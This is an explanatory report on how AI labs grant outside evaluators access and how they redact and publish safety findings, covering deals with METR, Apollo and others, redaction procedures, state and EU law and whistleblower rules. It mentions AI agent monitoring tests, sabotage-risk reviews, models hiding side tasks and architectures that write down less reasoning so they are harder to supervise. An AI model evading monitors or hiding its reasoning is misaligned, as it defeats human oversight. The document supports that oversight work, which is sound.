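OpenAI also gave feedback on the draft, and the researchers edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They write that they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. As in the illustrative calculation, concern about future access affected the text even though METR had taken no payment, only free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

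OpenAI also set the range of dates under investigation, and the agreed scope excluded earlier incidents, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes. The researchers first had two days on site. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a fuller set of transcripts for the last visit. The additional access made the investigation considerably better, but it depended on OpenAI's willingness to help. OpenAI commented on the researchers' draft, but the researchers did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it was published.

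### A report with cuts that nobody could disclose

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

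Secrecy was easier to justify here than in the Hugging Face report, because a full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help someone evade it. That is a reason to keep a passage's contents private, but not to hide from readers that OpenAI had removed it.

Whether evaluators may flag a lab's cuts affects how much readers can learn from a published report. Suppose a lab removes something important from one report in five. If evaluators are free to flag such cuts and always do, a report without a flag is missing nothing important. If the contract forbids flags, readers can't tell which reports are incomplete. METR and Redwood worked under both kinds of terms at OpenAI within the same few weeks, so readers can't infer the terms of one report from those of another.

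### Promises in September, negotiations in October

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay promising to embed outside evaluators in the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also give evaluators access like an employee's. Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". It proposed that both sides agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Under the proposal, assessors would control their findings, and labs could protect sensitive information.

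At the end of the month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the one-page document did not specify how the reviews should work or who could edit the results. Labs and evaluators would have to settle both questions in their contracts.

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately asked for much more control over evaluators' publications than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said the labs were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

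Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to familiar evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

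The original claim rests on unnamed sources, but the companies' replies contradict it less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the whole text, but a company can change a report's meaning by removing a few paragraphs. OpenAI's statement about disclosing redactions also described a practice it had not followed in the summer test of its monitoring system.

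Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such clauses are common between companies, and their effect depends on what "confidential" covers. The evaluator can publish most of what it finds if the term covers only trade secrets and personal data, but the lab can in effect veto the report if it covers everything the evaluator learns on the premises.

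### Six arrangements compared

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them as part of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

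On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo announced. The table shows the known terms of both companies' arrangements as of late November.

| Arrangement | Access | Choice of staff to interview | Payment | Lab's right of comment | Lab's right of redaction | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
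|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | METR takes no money from AI companies | No veto over findings; comment terms not reported | Narrow categories only | Yes, and it can dispute them |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Planned to resemble an employee's; more limited than METR's in October | Details unsettled | Anthropic pays Faculty's parent, Accenture | Anthropic reserves comment and approval for new evaluators | Details unsettled | Details unsettled |
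| OpenAI and METR | Selected model versions and records from one large training run | Not reported | METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval of the full text | Confidential information | Yes, if they are major, under OpenAI's stated practice |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months, limited to agreed questions, models and periods | OpenAI selects staff; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | As for METR | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and it can explain their effect |
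| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with selected models, safety tests and documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Not reported | As for METR | Confidential information; results on internal-only models stay private | As for METR |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to models and systems | Not reported | Not reported | As for METR | Confidential information | As for METR |

METR has the strongest publication rights at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can require redactions to protect customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' internal design. METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic has removed and whether it agrees with the redactions. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike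 those banks, which can't choose their inspectors, Anthropic chose METR.

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started in Anthropic's lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Extending trust gradually is sensible, but SecureBio knows that Anthropic will read this review before deciding whether to improve its terms.

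Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule about conversations with staff. If an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but Apollo may have to ask OpenAI about what an employee said, and OpenAI could then guess who said it.

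OpenAI also agreed not to redact material from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable. Conjecture similarly distinguished protecting its reputation from legitimate secrecy when it excluded "PR hazards" from its policy. OpenAI's commitment is hard to enforce because an embarrassing figure may also reveal something about how the company trains its models. OpenAI could then honestly call the figure confidential, and Apollo would have no easy way to show that embarrassment was the real reason for removing it.

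Goodfire will publish what it learns as its work progresses, but its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi thought the arrangement looked like contract work for OpenAI. Such work can make a model safer without giving the public an independent account of it.

### Who pays

METR can refuse company money because it has other donors. In August, it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

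Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also said it would be better for the money to come from a shared fund or from government.

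Accenture can do the same work for other AI developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. An evaluator with several clients can better afford to lose one over a harsh report. But other labs will look at how Accenture treated Anthropic before they hire the firm, so the prospect of their business could also encourage it to be gentle.

### Why labs want to hold something back

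The labs worry most about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Even an honest researcher who has seen one company's training methods might recognise the same idea at the other and ask a revealing question. One proposal in the October talks was to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from simultaneously working at another. This would protect secrets with modest drawbacks if it applied only to individuals. If it covered whole organisations, each lab would have fewer qualified evaluators to choose from, and nobody could compare two labs from the inside.

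An evaluator adds less to the risk of a leak when more people already know the secret. If ten employees know it and everyone is 99 percent reliable, as in one column of the earlier table on leaks, telling METR's six researchers raises the chance of a leak from about 10 to 15 percent. If 500 employees know it, a leak is almost certain anyway. A lab therefore has good reason to restrict evaluators' access to its few closely guarded designs, but much less reason to hide facts that most of its staff know.

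Security is also a concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information. An evaluator that keeps several labs' secrets would be an obvious target for thieves. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, company staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. Measures like these protect information without letting the lab edit a report, so a lab that uses them should need fewer redactions. An escort becomes a problem, though, if she sits in on an evaluator's interviews with her colleagues.

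Architecture is the hardest category. Anthropic doesn't share it with METR even at the highest tier, because it considers it likely to leak. The Wall Street Journal reported that over the summer, people at some AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. That could make models more capable and harder to supervise. Competitors would like to know how such a design works, but the public also has an interest in knowing whether supervisors can still follow what the model is doing.

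An evaluator could answer the public's question without describing the model's design. It could report that a new model writes down less of its reasoning and that existing monitors catch fewer failures as a result, and disclose that the technical explanation was left out at the lab's request. But the evaluator needs enough access to discover these problems and a contract that lets it publish its conclusion.

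### What critics want

On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The number of signatories later passed 200. According to AFP, they wanted evaluators that leading AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no reward depending on their findings. The signatories also called for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation.

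The letter does not rule out payment. Anthropic's fee to Accenture, Faculty's parent company, would meet the condition on rewards if it did not depend on what Faculty found. The condition on other business may be harder for Accenture to meet, since it helps companies and governments adopt AI. If much of that work involved Claude, Anthropic's model, Accenture would have a reason to want Claude to look safe.

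METR made its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees can tell an evaluator about problems it would not have thought to look for.

OpenAI's November arrangements disappointed many critics on this point. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI replied that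 no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Critics also objected to the assessments' narrow scope. Scope matters because even an evaluator with complete editorial freedom can publish only what its assignment lets it discover. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Zvi noted that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI was keeping its own safety commitments. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR can publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models.

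Mother Jones reported that OpenAI could often approve each member of the assessors' teams. It argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company a final say over so much of what evaluators examine. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) But no law forced OpenAI to accept the assessors, and it might have invited fewer of them under stricter conditions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord's signatories didn't define independent evaluation, so even a narrow assessment could count towards those commitments.

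### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

An evaluator's right to interview employees is of little use if the employees are afraid to talk. In September, OpenAI's security team questioned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking secrets about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. About a week later it fired all three, The Wall Street Journal reported.

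OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this account and say they never shared confidential information outside the company or received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. They had raised concerns internally about designs that would make AI systems harder to understand and control, and had pressed for companies to cooperate more on safety.

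Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of leaking information to the news site The Information, which Greenblatt denies. Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been one of OpenAI's contacts for that investigation and had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. He exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, a private messaging app. Balesni says Korbak had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

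According to Balesni and Korbak, OpenAI's leaders said they fired the two partly for using disappearing messages. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

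Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and with whom. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks its designs, and disappearing messages make such a leak harder to rule out. Korbak says such messages are also a common security precaution in Silicon Valley.

Whichever account is right, dismissing three employees after an inquiry into contact with an outsider could discourage others from helping evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help a company that had caught a real leak, because it could point to the rule the employee had broken.

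All three have criticised OpenAI's November arrangements. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week, even though Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. If he is right, OpenAI used its control over access to bargain over a public commitment.

### Tests for any agreement

A reader can learn a good deal about an evaluation from its contract, or from the evaluator's description of it. These questions apply to an agreement with any lab:

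1. Can the lab stop or delay the report? A right to comment is harmless if it expires after a fixed number of days. Without a deadline, slow comments can have the same effect as a veto.
2. Who defines "confidential"? A short list, such as customer data and architecture, limits the lab. A right to remove any nonpublic information covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees.
3. Can the evaluator reveal that the lab has cut something, and whether the cut affects the conclusions? It should be able to do this without the lab's agreement on the wording.
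4. Who chose the questions, the dates and the data? The evaluator should be free to publish a list of what it asked for and did not get.
5. Can employees talk to the evaluator without a manager knowing? If the lab selects every interviewee, the evaluator should tell readers so. Staff also need written protection for answering honestly.
6. What does the evaluator stand to lose by being harsh? Fees, free computing, other business with the lab and hopes of better access can all influence its judgment. Access for a fixed term, which the lab can end early only for a serious breach of the rules, reduces the pressure.
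7. Could the evaluator publish the most damaging true sentence it is likely to write? For the hospital software, that sentence would give the 83 percent failure rate. If the lab could remove the number and forbid the evaluator to mention the gap, hospitals should not treat the report as independent evidence that the product is safe.

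## Written reasons, redaction rules and appeals

When a lab cuts a passage from one of its papers, readers seldom learn what was cut or why. In the hypothetical hospital case, three people cut the same appendix for three different reasons, and the lab could have described all three as "removed for safety". A few procedural rules would make it harder to give such a vague explanation, without requiring the lab to show the public anything dangerous.

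### A separate ruling on each ground

Suppose the lab keeps a record of every cut. Each entry identifies the passage, gives one ground and a reason of a sentence or two, names the person who decided, and sets a date on which the cut lapses. Each reviewer rules on one ground only. The security reviewer asks whether a passage would help an attacker, and a commercial reviewer asks whether it would give away a trade secret. The communications office can comment on the draft but can't cut anything, because embarrassment is not a ground. (Conjecture's policy excluded it too.)

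The hospital paper describes both a dangerous method and a flaw in the lab's best-selling product. The reviewers might treat it like this:

| Passage | Security reviewer | Commercial reviewer | Communications office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that cheap retraining removes the model's refusals | Leaves it in, because customers need the warning | No claim | May suggest clearer wording |
| Success rates, including 83 percent | Leaves them in, because they don't tell an attacker what to do | No claim | May ask for a sentence saying that the figure applies only after an attack |
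| Training examples and settings for the attack | Cuts them until there is a fix, with a review after 90 days | May separately cut examples that reveal how the company trains its models to refuse | No say |
| Cost of the company's own safety training | Leaves it in | Cuts it for a year | No say |
| Conclusion that hospitals should not rely on the safeguards | Leaves it in | No claim | May question its accuracy, but the authors decide |

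The training examples have two entries in the record because they could help both a criminal and a competitor. If the company fixes the product after 60 days, the security entry lapses. The lab can then withhold the examples only on commercial grounds, and it has to say so in the published note. If nobody had made a commercial claim, the lab would have to publish the examples or record a reason it had not yet given.

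The lab's willingness to share the recipe privately with rival labs' security teams is also evidence of why it is withholding it. A company that refuses to send it even to vetted people under a secrecy agreement probably has some reason other than protecting the public.

A reviewer can still lie. An executive could pressure the security reviewer to write "hazard" next to the 83 percent success rate. But the reviewer would then be claiming, under her own name, that criminals could learn how to carry out an attack from that number, and any colleague who read the entry could see how weak the claim was.

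### Whether the stated reason is true

Outsiders have checked a company's stated reasons for redactions against the redacted text at least once. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The public version had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four passages redacted as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR would also have relabelled the public safety redaction as "public safety and operational security". It thought publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little more about the risk, though the company could have released part of one with little downside. The labels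 were slightly inaccurate, but METR found no sign that the redactions concealed a warning.

The same review shows that a rule requiring a company to explain its redactions doesn't cover facts the company never put in its report. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in a test of how well the model could hide a suspicious side task. The report didn't mention either point, and METR did not assess whether it should have.

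In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

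That reason combines two grounds, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

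Hazard and trade secrecy may both be sincere reasons for redaction, and they favour cutting the same passages, so it would help to rule on them separately. Someone with no interest in Anthropic's sales could review the redacted items and mark those that a reckless competitor could actually use. The rest would stay out of the report as trade secrets, without the extra deference that people give to a claim of hazard. METR's report does the next best thing and includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

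### Refusal logs, expiry dates and appeals

American freedom of information law is a partial model for how an AI lab could handle redactions and appeals. A federal agency that blacks out part of a document must mark the legal exemption it relies on and release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The requester can appeal to the head of the agency and then sue. In the lawsuit, the agency usually has to produce a list that describes each document it withheld and gives the reason, and a judge may read the full text in private. No court reviews an AI lab's decisions about what to withhold from publication, so the lab would have to create the final stage of appeal itself.

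A log of refusals matters because a single decision rarely proves anything. Suppose that over two years a lab's researchers write 30 papers describing attacks on AI models, 15 on the lab's own models and 15 on other companies'. The lab withholds 9 of the papers about its own models and 3 of the others, citing hazard each time. If the target made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

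There could still be an innocent explanation, because researchers know their own company's models better and so their papers may help attackers more. But whoever reads the log would know which nine papers to examine. The log can be useful even if the public sees only totals, such as how many papers the lab refused on each ground and how many of those were about its own products.

Expiry dates deal with restrictions that people forget. An author who has moved to another project may never ask whether a fix has made her withheld appendix harmless. What happens at expiry should depend on why the material was withheld. A dangerous recipe shouldn't become public because a busy reviewer missed a deadline, so material withheld as hazardous should stay unpublished until someone makes a new decision and gives a fresh reason. Material withheld for commercial reasons can be published automatically, since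 a missed deadline mainly hurts the company that missed it. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo at least has an end date, unlike Google's open-ended delay of 2023.

Appeals correct only the decisions that someone contests. If a lab wrongly withholds 20 percent of its safe papers, authors appeal half of those decisions, and the appeal body reverses three-quarters of the mistakes it sees, the lab still wrongly withholds 12.5 percent of its safe papers. Authors are least likely to appeal when a senior manager wanted the material withheld. The appeal body could therefore also review a random sample of uncontested refusals from the log.

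The people who hear appeals should not report to the person who made the original decision or to the executive responsible for the product. A committee of the company's directors might be suitable, or an outside expert bound by a confidentiality agreement. Appeals also need a deadline, since an open-ended delay amounts to a refusal.

### What the law lets a company remove

No law described here makes an AI company publish its researchers' papers or explain why it withholds them. The redaction rules apply to safety documents that the law requires.

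California's SB 53 was the first American law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Large developers must publish a yearly framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute also allows redactions needed for public safety or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

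New York's RAISE Act has almost the same rules. Davis Polk reports that it permits redactions that are "necessary" on the same five grounds. Large developers must also send the state's Department of Financial Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

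Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the law. The auditor could therefore compare each redaction with the reason given for it, and would have to report any departure from the law.

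The company then publishes the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and may redact that too. It sends a copy to the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper (2026) points out that neither the agency nor any other state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit. If an auditor criticised a redaction, the company could decide how much of the criticism to publish, but it would have to describe and justify any cut.

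The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must protect the trade secrets in it. The Act doesn't require developers to publish their safety tests. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets more detailed terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models, redacted only where national security law requires it. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The summaries may leave out anything that would weaken the developers' safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

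| Rules | Must the company explain its cuts to the public? | Who sees the full version? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | The company, which keeps it for five years | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | The company, which keeps it for five years | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | The auditor; the company keeps the full audit while it deploys a frontier model and for five more years | Mostly takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
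| EU AI Act and its code | The code doesn't require a reason for each removal | The AI Office, for companies that signed the code | Duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 for the start of fines |

The American states give the public a redacted document with explanations, so a reader in California can see that a company has cut something for "public safety" but cannot check whether that reason is valid. The EU gives a regulator the full document and may give the public very little. The regulator's officials could spot a false claim of hazard but might not be able to tell anyone outside the agency.

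Embarrassment is not a permitted ground for redaction in California or New York. The hospital software company might still argue that its 83 percent failure rate is a trade secret, because competitors would use the figure to win customers. A hospital that doubted this couldn't sue under any of the three state laws. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

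### How companies redact their own risk reports

Anthropic has the most detailed published rules of the three leading labs. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its precautions. It may redact the public version for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general.

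The policy's list of reasons is explicitly incomplete, so it doesn't rule out cuts to protect Anthropic's reputation. The intellectual property heading also covers "other confidential business information", which might explain why a passage with no intellectual property had that label in the Opus 4.6 report.

At least 200 employees must receive the full report. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance received it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Those who receive the full report can still check the public version against it and object if the public version misleads.

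An outside review becomes compulsory only when two conditions hold together:

1. The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research, or has contributed to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.
2. The redactions remove so much that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it.

Anthropic must then show the reviewer everything except what it has to withhold for legal reasons. It asks for public comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified and struck a reasonable balance between its interests and the public's. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company, must approve the choice of reviewers. Since April, the Trust has also been able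 to request a review when the two conditions don't apply.

Anthropic largely decides whether the first condition applies, and in August the decision was close. The commentator Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company judged AI to be speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". He writes that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. The public sentence did not show how narrow the margin was.

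METR could say so because Anthropic had shared the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Another METR review of the same report had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact it or veto its publication. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and details of method after Anthropic's feedback. But a reviewer who needs the company's consent to publish lacks the freedom that the policy promises for a full external review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the policy's February rewrite, describes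 the Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is looser about redaction. OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact or summarise them where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. It doesn't promise to mark each cut. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the internal safety advisers' recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

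The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have no comparable procedure for redactions and focus on notifying governments. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with, DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate authorities, subject to confidentiality. A government might learn of a hazard before anyone else, but the framework gives the public no way to tell whether a redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons.

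### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can also deprive people of a warning by publishing it late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

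Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Experts told TechCrunch that the card lacked important safety details. In August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

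Google's answer is partly persuasive. The company published the card two months before the model's general release in June, ahead of its own schedule. Early results can also be wrong, and a rushed card might mislead people. But the public was already using the model in March, and calling it "experimental" didn't make it safer. If Google had finished the tests before the March release, as Doshi said it had, it could have published a provisional summary the same day.

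California now requires companies to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. The requirement doesn't cover a model that a company makes available mainly for development or evaluation. A company might claim that exception for a release it calls experimental, but the argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

Outside reviews can be late as well. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later.

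### Employees who think a warning is being suppressed

If a lab refuses to publish a warning, an appeal lets someone else reconsider that judgment and can lead the lab to publish the paper. A whistleblower complaint is usually an allegation that the company has broken a rule or created a danger. It can start an investigation, but a regulator who receives it may have no power to order publication.

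California protects employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks if they warn regulators or their employer about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the state's AI law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The researcher who wrote the hospital paper might qualify if she feared a coordinated attack on many hospitals, but might not if she expected a series of smaller break-ins. She would have a stronger case if the company had published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, because that would break the law. These provisions don't protect her if she gives the paper to a newspaper.

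Under the Illinois law, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, give the employee who made the report monthly updates and summarise the reports for directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this as an advance on California, though California's statute already has a similar requirement. The attorney general will also run a hotline for staff in Illinois. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

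Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. It goes further in that it can protect people who go public after the authorities have failed to act, or because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and can choose who receives the report. The options include an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company must investigate, keep a record and update the board every quarter. In March, Anthropic (2026) also announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

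That channel would help an employee who found an undisclosed redaction in a Risk Report, because the policy forbids such redactions. It would help much less if managers had declined to publish her research paper, since the policy doesn't require them to publish it. Anonymity would also give her little protection if few people had read the draft.
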